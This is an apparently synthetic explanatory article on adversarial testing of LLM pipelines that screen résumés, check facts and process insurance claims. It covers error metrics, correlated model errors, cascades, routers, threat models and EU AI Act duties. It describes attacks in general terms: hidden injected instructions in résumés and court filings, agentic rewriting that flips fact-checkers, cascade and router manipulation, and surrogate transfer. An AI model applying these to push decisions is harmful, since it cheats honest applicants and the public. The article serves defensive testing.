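# Adversarial testing of LLM classification pipelines used for high-stakes decisions

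## What these pipelines are and why ordinary accuracy is not enough

Adversarial testing means attacking a system with the methods of someone who would profit from its mistakes, so that the owner learns how it fails before that person does. Security engineers have long done this to their own networks and call it penetration testing. It now also matters for systems that use language models to sort people, claims and documents into categories that have consequences, such as interview or reject, pay or refuse, and true or false. In many of these systems, the person who wants a particular answer also writes the text that the system classifies.

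A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Older text classifiers were single models that took in a sentence and returned a probability for each category. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can do a classifier's job if its instructions include the question and the allowed answers. Organisations often add other components, such as software that extracts text from a PDF, a search tool that looks for evidence, a threshold that turns a score into a yes or no, or a person who checks some of the results. The whole chain from input text to decision is a pipeline. Each component is a stage, and the language model that gives the verdict is the judging model.

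### One application and one claim, from input to decision

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one accounting post. An applicant uploads a résumé as a PDF, and the intake stage extracts its text. Software then pastes the text below the company's instructions, which might be to score the résumé from 0 to 100 against a list of requirements, and sends both to the judging model. The model returns 71. The company's threshold is 70, so the résumé goes on to a recruiter, who spends a minute on it and books an interview. An applicant with 69 gets a rejection email, and quite possibly no person opens the file.

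*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) points out that this arrangement inverts the usual relationship between an assessor and the material, because the person being assessed supplies the document. The judging model also receives the company's instructions and the applicant's words as one run of text, and a law-firm commentary on Mondaq warns employers that models cannot reliably tell the two apart.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages that evidence-based fact-checking systems share: intake, evidence search, and a comparison of the claim with the evidence. Given the political claim "The governor cut school funding by a third", the pipeline turns it into a search, collects the results, and passes the claim and the evidence to a model that answers true or false. Bethany and colleagues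 attacked one such research system, Verifact, which in their test used Google's search service and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Whoever writes a claim has no direct access to the evidence, but the wording affects both what the search finds and how the model judges the claim.

Someone also has to decide where to draw the line between false and true. The claims in that test came from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation that grades statements on six levels. The researchers followed the convention of counting "half true" and above as true and "mostly false" and below as false. Any pipeline that reduces a graded question to two answers has such a line, and the cases close to it are presumably the easiest to push across.

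### Where organisations use them

In hiring, the pipeline decides which applicants reach a recruiter. Applicants write the input themselves, and one who is wrongly passed gains a chance at a job at the expense of someone better qualified. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) treats résumé screening as a widely used application and covers nearly 200,000 real résumés. According to Mondaq, about one percent of them contained hidden text meant for the software.

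According to Marques in *Prompt injection*, all of Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, a generative tool that helps judges and their staff draft rulings. The parties' lawyers write the filings, and a party gains if the tool gives little attention to the weak points in its case. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports that a court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers in May 2026 over a hidden instruction to the court's AI that Galileu had detected. Galileu only loosely fits the definition of a classification pipeline, since it helps write a draft and the judge decides, but a biased draft is still a poor starting point for the judge.

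It is hard to say how common such tools are in other courts. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports a conference panellist's figure that over 60 percent of US federal judges have used AI at least once in their work. That could include anything from searching for a case to using a tool that reads every motion. Connecticut's courts, for example, do not run AI on filings.

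Insurers offer the most detailed public descriptions of a full chain. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims under AUD 500 for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven software agents. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent oversees data security. Four others check the policy, look up the weather, search for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then writes a summary for a human, who decides whether to pay. Customers write the claims themselves, and a customer who made a false claim would gain if it were approved.

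Allianz handles many German pet insurance claims without staff involvement. The customer uploads documents such as an invoice, character-recognition software extracts the text, and AI models check fields such as the date and policy number. Uncertain cases go to staff. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7 percent of claims were fully automated in 2025.

These are Allianz's descriptions of its own products, and they do not specify which components are language models. A tester would also want to know what the human in Nemo does. In the earlier account, a person makes every payout decision. In the later one, Allianz stresses that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. The two accounts may be compatible, but if staff closely checked only the potential rejections, a false claim that looked normal would get less scrutiny than an honest claim that looked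 unusual.

Bethany and colleagues list content moderation alongside medical triage and financial compliance as a high-stakes setting for multi-stage systems. They tested four fact-checking systems, a mix of research prototypes and commercial services, so their results apply to a platform's moderation system only by analogy. These systems decide whether a statement counts as true, and the statement's author writes the input. Both kinds of error can benefit someone, since a person spreading a false claim wants it labeled "true" and a propagandist may want a true report labeled "false".

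### What an average leaves out

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that a pipeline classifies correctly, can mislead even without an attacker. LIAR-New, the collection from which Bethany and colleagues took their sample, contains 1,957 PolitiFact statements, of which 1,663 are false. A program that always answered "false" would score 85 percent on the collection. Verifact scored 82.4 percent on a sample with the same balance of true and false statements.

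Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how a pipeline performs against attackers. It weights each kind of input by how often it appears in the test set, and test sets usually hold ordinary inputs, such as résumés by people trying to describe their careers or claims in politicians' own words. If an odd phrasing causes an error but appears in only one of every thousand test inputs, it lowers the average by a tenth of a percentage point, yet an attacker who finds it will use it every time.

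Let *f* be the pipeline, *x* one of *n* inputs and *y* its correct answer. Let *A(x)* be the set of answer-preserving versions of *x* that the attacker could submit, including *x* itself. A version is answer-preserving if its correct answer is still *y*. The bracket **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

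$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

The second line takes the minimum over *A(x)*, so a case counts as a failure if the pipeline gets even one version wrong.

Suppose each rewording of an input has a 5 percent chance of producing the wrong answer, an error rate most buyers would accept. If those failures were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real failures tend to cluster because some inputs are easily misclassified and others hardly ever are, which lowers the figure, but attackers who learn from their failed attempts raise it again.

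Nobody can search all of *A(x)*, so testers run a particular attack and count. Here are ten claims:

| Claims | Decision on the original | Decision after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong |

The pipeline gets eight of the ten originals right, so its clean accuracy is 80 percent. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct decisions that the attack turns into wrong ones, which is two out of eight, or 25 percent. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the pipeline classifies correctly after the attack, which is six out of ten, or 60 percent. If the attacker leaves the initially wrong cases alone, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, here 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

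Comparing systems takes at least two of these numbers. A rival pipeline might get seven of the ten originals right and lose only one of those seven to the attack. Its attack success rate of 14 percent looks far better than the first pipeline's 25 percent, and its clean accuracy of 70 percent looks worse than 80 percent, yet both pipelines get six right under attack. The last two measures also describe only one attack, and a weak attack can make a pipeline look more robust than it is. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and can be far above it.

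Published results show that a system with higher accuracy on ordinary claims can be less resistant to attack. Verifact was more accurate on such claims than ICL, another of the four systems tested (82.4 percent against 71.2), but the rewriting attack of Bethany and colleagues flipped its output more often, in about 40 percent of cases against 30. Accuracy may still be related to resistance, because the most accurate of the four systems was also the hardest to flip. But four systems are too few to predict a fifth system's resistance from its accuracy on ordinary claims.

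### Attacks designed for a single classifier

Researchers were breaking text classifiers well before anyone built these pipelines. In 2018, Gao and colleagues published DeepWordBug, which alters characters inside words to produce what look like typos to a person but what the classifier treats as unknown words. In 2020, Jin and colleagues published TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. That same year, Morris and colleagues released TextAttack, a toolkit that implements many such methods in one framework, so testers can run them against the same model and compare the results.

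TextFooler and similar attacks depend on the probability that the classifier returns to guide their word substitutions. Suppose a classifier rates a film review as negative with a probability of 92 percent. The attacking program replaces "dreadful" with "terrible", and the probability falls to 88 percent. It tries "frightful" instead, and the probability falls to 61 percent. Neither swap changes the decision, but the larger drop shows that the word matters and that "frightful" is the better replacement, so the program keeps it and moves on to the next word.

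Bethany and colleagues give three reasons why such attacks transfer badly to pipelines. First, the altered text must disrupt both the evidence search and the comparison that follows, whereas the older attacks had only one decision boundary to cross. Second, deployed systems tend to give decision-only feedback, which means that the attacker sees the final category but no probability, score or internal step that could guide the next attempt. Third, operators cap the number of requests and charge for each one, so the attacker has a query budget, which limits how many versions of one input it can submit. A word-by-word search can use up a small budget before it has identified which words matter.

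The point about tries looks the most secure. The point about feedback holds for TextFooler and similar tools, but other researchers had already built attacks that need only the final label, starting with Maheshwary and colleagues in 2021. Those attacks still work word by word against single models and tend to need many queries, and Bethany and colleagues did not include them in their comparison. They tested four older methods, whose attacks had to be developed on a surrogate, a stand-in system that returns probabilities. These older methods flipped at most 3.9 percent of decisions on the modern pipelines. Bethany and colleagues call the comparison structurally asymmetric because their own attack could query the real targets.

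The claim that several stages must fail together is too strong. If a reworded claim brings back the wrong evidence, a judging model can compare the two correctly and still return the wrong verdict. Bethany and colleagues allow for this elsewhere in the paper, where they write that some pipelines may fail at the search and others at the comparison. Their argument does imply that a test report showing a pipeline withstood TextFooler is weak evidence of safety, because that attack was never suited to such a pipeline.

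### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act adds a legal reason to test. It places special duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of all three and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4, which covers accidents, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

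Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must cover "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. A résumé or a claim that someone has reworded to get a wrong answer reasonably fits that description. The word "unauthorised" applies less clearly to a job applicant, since the employer invited the application. The sensible reading is that this invitation doesn't authorise the applicant to steer the software, but the wording is open to dispute.

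Article 15 sets no minimum score. Paragraph 2 leaves it to the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses why the provisions are difficult to put into practice in light of machine-learning research. As written, the article seems to let a provider meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting only clean accuracy. The duty to resist attacks would be harder to meet this way, because it is hard to see how a provider could show that its measures work without attacking the system.

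These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The National Law Review's summary of that list includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists migration and access to essential services. Neither summary mentions fact-checking or small insurance claims, so a provider of such a system has to check the annex itself.

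*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the date in July 2026, citing, among other things, delays in the technical standards that providers would use to comply. The part of the Act that contains Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety legislation. The amendment kept the reference to adversarial examples, which appears in the August 2026 copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

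The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore install a screening pipeline in November 2027 and remain outside Article 15 if the design stays much the same. Owners often replace their models, so many will face the question of whether a newer judging model in the same pipeline counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

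## Mapping the stages and how their failures combine

An attacker who sees only the pipeline's decisions, like the one Bethany and colleagues assumed, can tell that an attack worked but not which stage it broke. The pipeline's owner can look inside it, so a test should begin by mapping the stages.

### Drawing the map

The usual stages are intake, a pre-filter that discards some inputs, evidence search, a judging model, a vote or threshold, and a human reviewer, though few pipelines have all six. For each stage, the map records what text enters, who could have written it, what the stage outputs, and what the system logs.

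The authorship column takes the most work to fill in, because pipelines merge texts from different people and a software diagram doesn't show who wrote what. In the résumé example, the software might also look up the applicant's website, which the applicant also wrote. A sensible rule is to label a text as open to attack if someone who would gain from an error could have written any part of it. Anything a model produces from that text should get the same label, since a summary of an applicant's letter still reflects what the applicant chose to write.

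A stage's outputs include anything an outsider can observe, such as a stated reason, a score or a delay. The logs should let a tester rerun one stage on the same input. For evidence search, they should include the documents as the model read them, because web pages may later change.

### A map of a fact-checker

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) is a survey that describes four stages of fact-checking. Claim detection picks out statements that are specific and important enough to check. Evidence retrieval corresponds to the evidence search, and verdict prediction to the judging model. Justification production writes an explanation. The map below adds a threshold and a human reviewer, which some pipelines also have.

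| Stage | Text that enters | Who could have written it | What leaves | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim detection (intake and pre-filter) | A post or article | Whoever is spreading the claim | A claim to check, or nothing | Discarded text as well as selected claims |
| Evidence search | The claim, as a query, and the documents searched | The claim's author, and anyone who can publish where the tool searches | A set of documents | The query and the full documents |
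| Judging model | Instructions, claim and documents | The operator, the claim's author and the documents' authors | A verdict or score | The whole assembled text and the raw answer |
| Threshold | The score | The judging model | A category | The score and the threshold in force |
| Justification | Claim, documents and verdict | The same people, plus the judging model | An explanation, often public | The explanation and the documents it cites |
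| Human reviewer | Claim, verdict and explanation | The claim's author, the documents' authors and the models | The final decision | What the reviewer opened and changed |

The survey by Liu and colleagues found 38 attacks that write or alter claims and 13 that write or alter evidence. Others create matched pairs of claims and evidence with misleading content. The survey also sorts attacks by the component they target, listing only evidence retrieval and verdict prediction. A tester who reran every attack in the survey could therefore leave claim detection untested. Yet if someone words a false claim so vaguely that the pre-filter rejects it as uncheckable, it never reaches the later stages.

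The justification row matters because an explanation that helps honest readers can also show an attacker which facts the verdict depended on. In one family of attacks, the attacker uses the justification for a claim as a guide to writing false evidence about it.

### Search followed by judgment

Once the map exists, the tester can ask how much a failure at one stage damages the final decision. Call the evidence good if it is enough to settle the claim, and bad otherwise. Then

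$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{good})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{good}) + P(\text{bad})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{bad})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that rephrased formal claims in chatty, conversational language. One search tool's recall, the share of relevant documents it found, fell from 90 percent to 72.2 percent. Recall isn't quite the same as the chance of good evidence, but it will do for an illustration. Suppose the judging model is right 95 percent of the time with good evidence and 50 percent with bad. Before the rephrasing, the pipeline is right in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5 percent of cases. Afterwards the figure is 82.5 percent.

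Search lost almost 18 points but the pipeline lost only 8, because search's loss is multiplied by the gap between the two conditional accuracies, here 45 points. Bad evidence can also be worse than no evidence. If the attacker plants documents that argue for the wrong answer, the judging model might be right in only 10 percent of the bad cases, which would lower the pipeline's accuracy to 71.4 percent.

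A model can reach high accuracy on bad evidence just because of the mix of true and false claims in the test set. If it answers "false" whenever it finds no evidence, a mostly false collection such as LIAR-New will raise its accuracy, but it will fail on nearly every true claim whose evidence is missing. The tester should therefore estimate the terms separately for true and false claims, and estimate them again under attack, since a reworded claim can confuse the judging model even when the search has worked.

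Using the logs, a person marks each set of retrieved documents as good or bad, and the tester counts the correct verdicts in each group. For a more direct check, the tester replaces the retrieved documents with evidence known to be good and runs the judging model again. If the error disappears, better search would have prevented it. If it remains, the fault is in how the model compares the claim with the evidence. Liu and colleagues note that better retrieval does not guarantee better verdicts, especially when a claim requires combining several facts, so an owner who spends the whole budget on search may see little improvement.

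### Screens in series

Some pipelines run several checks in a row and let an input through only if it passes all of them. For example, an insurer might use a fraud detector, a document check and a judging model. If each misses 10 percent of bad inputs and the misses are independent, 0.1 percent of bad inputs pass all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose all three screens miss the same 4 percent of bad inputs because they share a weakness, such as relying on the same text extraction. Each screen still misses 10 percent overall, so testing them individually gives the same results as before. But at least 4 percent of bad inputs now pass all three, which is 40 times the 0.1 percent expected if the screens failed independently. An attacker who discovers the weakness can design every input to exploit it.

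Extra screens can also wrongly reject more inputs from honest people. If each of three screens independently rejects 2 percent of good inputs, together they reject 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 percent. If all three reject the same good inputs, the total stays at 2 percent. Shared errors therefore let more bad inputs through than independent errors do, but reject fewer good ones.

Whether another screen helps also depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster has to get past every screen, so adding one can help. But it also gives another chance to an attacker who wants the pipeline to reject a true report or an honest rival, because only one screen has to wrongly reject them.

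### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same errors, although organisations often buy from several companies in the hope that the errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000 others. Among the 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 percent of the cases where both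 were wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have left 0.3 percent with none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor fits for the job, so the gap isn't entirely due to error. But it shows that when one model ranks an applicant low, another is more likely to do the same.

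Two models that both err on a yes-or-no question always give the same wrong answer, so the useful measure for a yes-or-no pipeline is whether they err on the same inputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task that closely resembles comparing a claim with evidence. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct.

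Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes. Let *k* be the number of models and ρ the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if all the models fail on exactly the same inputs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

On the main dataset, the correlation ρ between the models was 0.391, so the nine models were statistically equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, but would have been right on roughly 94 percent if the models had erred independently. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

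Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers, so many were hard and some had no clear answer. An everyday workload might produce fewer unanimous errors. The comparison with the best single model also slightly understates the benefit of voting, because an owner may not know in advance which model is best. The best model on the main dataset scored 71.8 percent, practically the same as the vote, but a different model was best on the second dataset. Picking a model at random would score 67.5 percent on average on the main dataset, which is lower than the vote.

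The problem seems to persist in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on picking the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together at 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

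That correlation changes the value of a second opinion. If two models each err with probability *e*, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

With *e* at 8 percent and ρ at 0.56, both models are wrong in 4.8 percent of cases. The second model catches about 40 percent of the first model's errors, whereas an independent one would catch 92 percent.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between these leading models and small open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so using one as a second opinion would produce objections to many correct verdicts. A vote of five small models and six leading ones was right on 91.5 percent of the pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three-company panel. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed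 panel did better, at 71.3 percent against 68.0. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number of votes measures statistical information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be, so an owner has to measure the vote's accuracy on labelled cases.

All these correlations come from ordinary inputs, but an attacker tries to raise them. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that injected attacks transferred between open models in up to 62.6 percent of cases. An owner who estimates shared errors only on clean data may well underestimate them on adversarial inputs, which matter most.

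### Votes, cascades and routers

The arrangements below all use several models, but they differ in what an attacker has to do. The last two columns compare each arrangement with a single strong model.

| Arrangement | When a bad input gets through | What it adds for an attacker | What it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens in series | Every screen misses it | More places to cause a wrongful rejection | Weaknesses that only some screens have |
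| Majority vote | More than half the models approve it | Little, if all models read the same text | Weaknesses that only a minority have |
| Cascade | A cheap model approves it and the system accepts that answer, or the last model approves it | The cheap model and the rule for stopping | Nothing |
| Router | The chosen model approves it | The routing program and the weakest model it can choose | Nothing |

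Some direct evidence supports voting. Maloyan's attack succeeded in 73.8 percent of attempts against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and in 19.3 percent against a committee of seven varied models. Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable open model in the study, so an owner who already uses a stronger model should expect a smaller gain. Voting among judging models also doesn't protect the stages before it, so all seven could still read the same planted document.

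A cascade saves money by running a cheap model first. A decision module, often a small language model itself, reads the input and the cheap model's answer, and either accepts the answer or passes the input to a stronger model. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, work out what this costs in accuracy. With two models, inputs that go on to the strong model get the same answer as if the cheap one had never existed, so only the inputs that stop early make a difference:

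$$P(\text{cascade wrong}) - P(\text{strong wrong}) = P(\text{stop})\,\big[P(\text{cheap wrong}\mid\text{stop}) - P(\text{strong wrong}\mid\text{stop})\big]$$

A cascade performs worse than its strong model alone if the strong model is better on the inputs that stop early. Sun and colleagues call this condition mild, but it did not hold in one of their own cascades. On clean inputs, that cascade was right 78 percent of the time and its strong model 76 percent, so the earlier model must have done better on the inputs that stopped early. A cascade can therefore be a good design for ordinary inputs.

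The same cascade's accuracy fell to 21 percent when the researchers appended to its inputs a string of characters optimised to make the cheap model err and the decision module accept the error. The strong model, given the same altered inputs, still got 63 percent right. The decision module's own accuracy fell from 86.5 percent to 18 percent. The attacker in this test could read the internals of every component, which few outsiders can do, but strings built on one cascade also worked on others. In a cascade of commercial models that the attack had not been optimised for, accuracy fell from 93.5 percent to 76 percent, while the accuracy of its strong model alone fell from 94.5 percent to 87 percent.

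The owner of a cascade should therefore log where each input stopped, and test the strong model separately on the inputs that never reached it. A pipeline that acts on confident decisions and sends the rest to a person has the same structure, with the person in place of the strong model.

Attackers can also push more inputs to later stages. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes an attack on cascades that handle images and text, in which a pattern around the border of an image lowers the cheap model's confidence. More inputs then go to the expensive model, which still answers them well. The immediate harm is a higher bill, but if the last stage is a human reviewer, many more referrals could leave less time for each case.

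A router chooses a model before any model has answered. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) found short strings that made routers send almost any query to the expensive model, even when the attacker did not know how the router worked. Adding an instruction to treat the query as complex did not work well. Many routers are scoring programs that don't follow instructions, so a tester who tries only injected commands may wrongly conclude that a router is safe.

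For classification, rerouting an input to a weaker model is more worrying than rerouting it to a stronger one. *RerouteGuard* (2026) lists both this and rerouting to a less secure model as possible attacks. Shafran and colleagues suggest that steering harmful content away from the model trained to recognise it could help the content escape detection, but they leave testing this to future work. Until someone tests it, the safest check is to send each test input to every model the router could choose and count the worst result.

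### What formal bounds cover

Tests sample only a few attacks, so a mathematical guarantee covering all possible attacks would be valuable. Maloyan's thesis proves several such guarantees for systems with more than one component and states the assumptions behind them.

For a search tool followed by a judging model, the bound limits how far the output can move when the input changes. Let *K*ᵣ be the most that the retrieved documents can change per unit of change in the claim. Let *K*_D be the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the documents, and *K*_X the most that it can change per unit of change in the claim itself. The whole system then has a limit of

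$$K_s \le K_D K_r + K_X$$

The product covers the route through the search, and the last term covers the claim's direct route to the judging model.

Suppose a fact-checker scores claims from 0 to 100. Each changed word replaces at most 5 percent of the documents and directly moves the score by at most 1 point. Replacing all the documents moves the score by at most 40 points. Each changed word can therefore move the score by at most 40 × 0.05 + 1 = 3 points in total, so an attacker whose claim is 20 points below the threshold must change at least seven words to reach it.

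This bound is useful only if the constants are small and known. Changing one word can bring back a different page of search results, and then the limit in the example rises to 41 points per word, which guarantees almost nothing. Maloyan notes that testers can generally only estimate the constants from samples, and the largest value in a sample can be lower than the true maximum, so the result is an estimate of sensitivity rather than a guarantee. The bound also assumes a fixed collection of documents. An attacker who plants evidence changes no words in the claim, so the formula gives a limit of zero, even though the score in the example could move by 40 points.

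A simpler result applies to strict chains, in which each stage reads only the previous stage's output. If small changes to the input leave the first stage's output unchanged, they can't affect later stages. This could justify an intake stage that strips out odd characters. The result holds only if each stage always gives the same output for the same input, which language models often don't. In a fact-checker, it also isn't enough for the evidence search to be unaffected, because the judging model reads the claim as well as the documents.

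Maloyan also gives a formula for chains in which any single error ruins the result. If each of *d* stages fails under attack with probability *V*, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − *V*)ᵈ. For example, a chain of three stages that each fail 10 percent of the time fails 27.1 percent of the time. The formula assumes that stages fail independently and that later stages don't repair earlier mistakes. If later stages can repair mistakes, the formula gives an upper limit. The true failure rate is also lower if stages tend to fail together. Shared errors have the opposite effect on a series of screens that fails only when every screen misses a bad input.

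For votes, the thesis proves that if more than half of an odd number of models give the same verdict on an input and keep it under every permitted small change, the majority verdict cannot change. The models need not be independent, but applying the theorem requires checking every permitted change for each of those models. It covers only changes within a set distance of the original, which excludes most injected commands. The theorem also holds when the stable verdict is wrong.

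Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding voters makes a majority vote more accurate, with accuracy approaching 100 percent. For example, a majority vote of three independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time is right 97.2 percent of the time. Maloyan calls independence an idealisation but argues that varied committees come close enough to benefit. Measurements by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues suggest that the benefit will often be much smaller than the theorem predicts.

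The other condition is easier to overlook. The formula should use each model's accuracy on the attacked inputs. If an attack cuts the accuracy of three independent models from 90 percent to 40 percent, their majority vote is right only 35.2 percent of the time, and adding more models like them lowers that further.

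## Deciding what the simulated attacker can see and how often it can try

An LLM fact-checker might withstand someone who submits one claim blind but fail against someone who can try a hundred wordings. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand what the attacker wants, which text it controls, what it knows, what it learns from each attempt and how many attempts it gets. Security engineers call these assumptions a threat model.

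*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives standard names for most of these choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

### Goals and control over text

An attacker may want a wrong approval, such as an undeserved interview, or a wrong rejection, such as a "false" label on a true report. NIST calls both integrity violations, because the attacker makes the system produce the output the attacker wants. An attacker may instead try to send human reviewers more cases than they can handle. This fits what NIST calls an availability breakdown, in which an attack denies other people timely and reliable service.

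Each goal needs its own test and score. Bethany and colleagues attacked both true and false claims, but about 425 of their 500 claims were false, so their overall success rates mostly measure how often false claims passed as true. An owner worried about wrong rejections would learn little from those rates.

A study can easily list flooding, which means overloading human reviewers with referrals, as an attacker's goal without testing it. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability, an option or a level on a scale instead of text. Services often place a confidence gate behind such a model, a rule that executes confident decisions automatically and sends the rest to a person. The study names "review load" as one of the attacker's two goals, but its search programs looked for wrong answers and produced extra referrals only as a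 by-product. A program that searched for low-confidence answers might produce more referrals.

To decide which text the simulated attacker controls, the tester can start from the authorship column of the pipeline map. Outsiders can normally alter a finished system's inputs but not its training data. NIST calls this testing data control. Hu and colleagues distinguish two tiers of this control. In the basic tier, the attacker writes part of the input, such as a note attached to an insurance claim. In the higher tier, the attacker can also edit the descriptions of the possible answers.

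Altering the documents that a pipeline retrieves is a separate capability, and studies disagree about how common it is. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let the attacker change only the claim, arguing that attackers often can't realistically control the evidence when a fact-checker searches the open web. This assumption fits a person posting alone better than a group that runs its own websites.

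### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, it knows little or nothing about the internals and uses the system as any customer would. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when an applicant has learned which model an employer uses to judge applicants but not the instructions the employer gave it.

A test report that calls an attack "black-box" should also state what feedback the attacker received and how many queries it was allowed, because the label covers very different levels of access. Bethany et al., Ou et al. and Hu et al. all use it, yet one attacker received ten true-or-false answers per claim and another received up to 1,024 sets of probabilities per question.

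Bethany and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, which is reasonable for someone spreading a lie. In practice, an attacker only needs to know which decision they want. For example, a job applicant can try to get an interview without knowing whether she deserves one.

### What each level of feedback allows

With access to the model's internals, a program can calculate which changes to the text would move the answer most. Because words are discrete, the program uses this calculation to shortlist replacements, then tests them. An insider may have this access, and anyone attacking a pipeline built on a freely downloadable model has it. The pipeline's owner may not have it if other companies own the judging model and the search engine.

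An attacker who sees only probabilities can run what NIST calls a score-based attack, such as TextFooler's word-by-word search. Even a failed attempt shows whether the change brought the classifier closer to a wrong decision, so many small gains can add up to one.

With decision-only feedback, every failed attempt gets the same reply, so the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless version. One way around this is to start from an input that already succeeds. In the Boundary Attack, developed for images, a program starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually changes it to resemble the picture the attacker wants misclassified, rejecting any step that restores the right answer. An applicant could in principle start from an invented résumé that passes and replace the inventions with true entries for as long as it still passes.

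Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A program with an open connection can easily send that many, but it is far more than an applicant could submit. Bethany and colleagues succeeded with ten queries because a language model proposed complete rewrites and a second agent used the record of failures to revise the instructions for the next rewrite.

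NIST's categories of score-based and decision-based attacks don't separately cover written explanations, which can also guide an attacker. If a pipeline publishes reasons for its decisions, the tester should therefore let the simulated attacker read them.

An attacker that gets no feedback from the pipeline has to develop its attack on a surrogate model. It builds or borrows a surrogate, searches for a version of its input that fools the surrogate, and submits that version to the real pipeline. The attack transfers if the real pipeline makes the same mistake, which is plausible because measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that different models often share errors. Some attackers train a surrogate to copy the target's answers, which requires queries to the target. Others attack several surrogates at once and hope that an input that fools them all will also fool the target.

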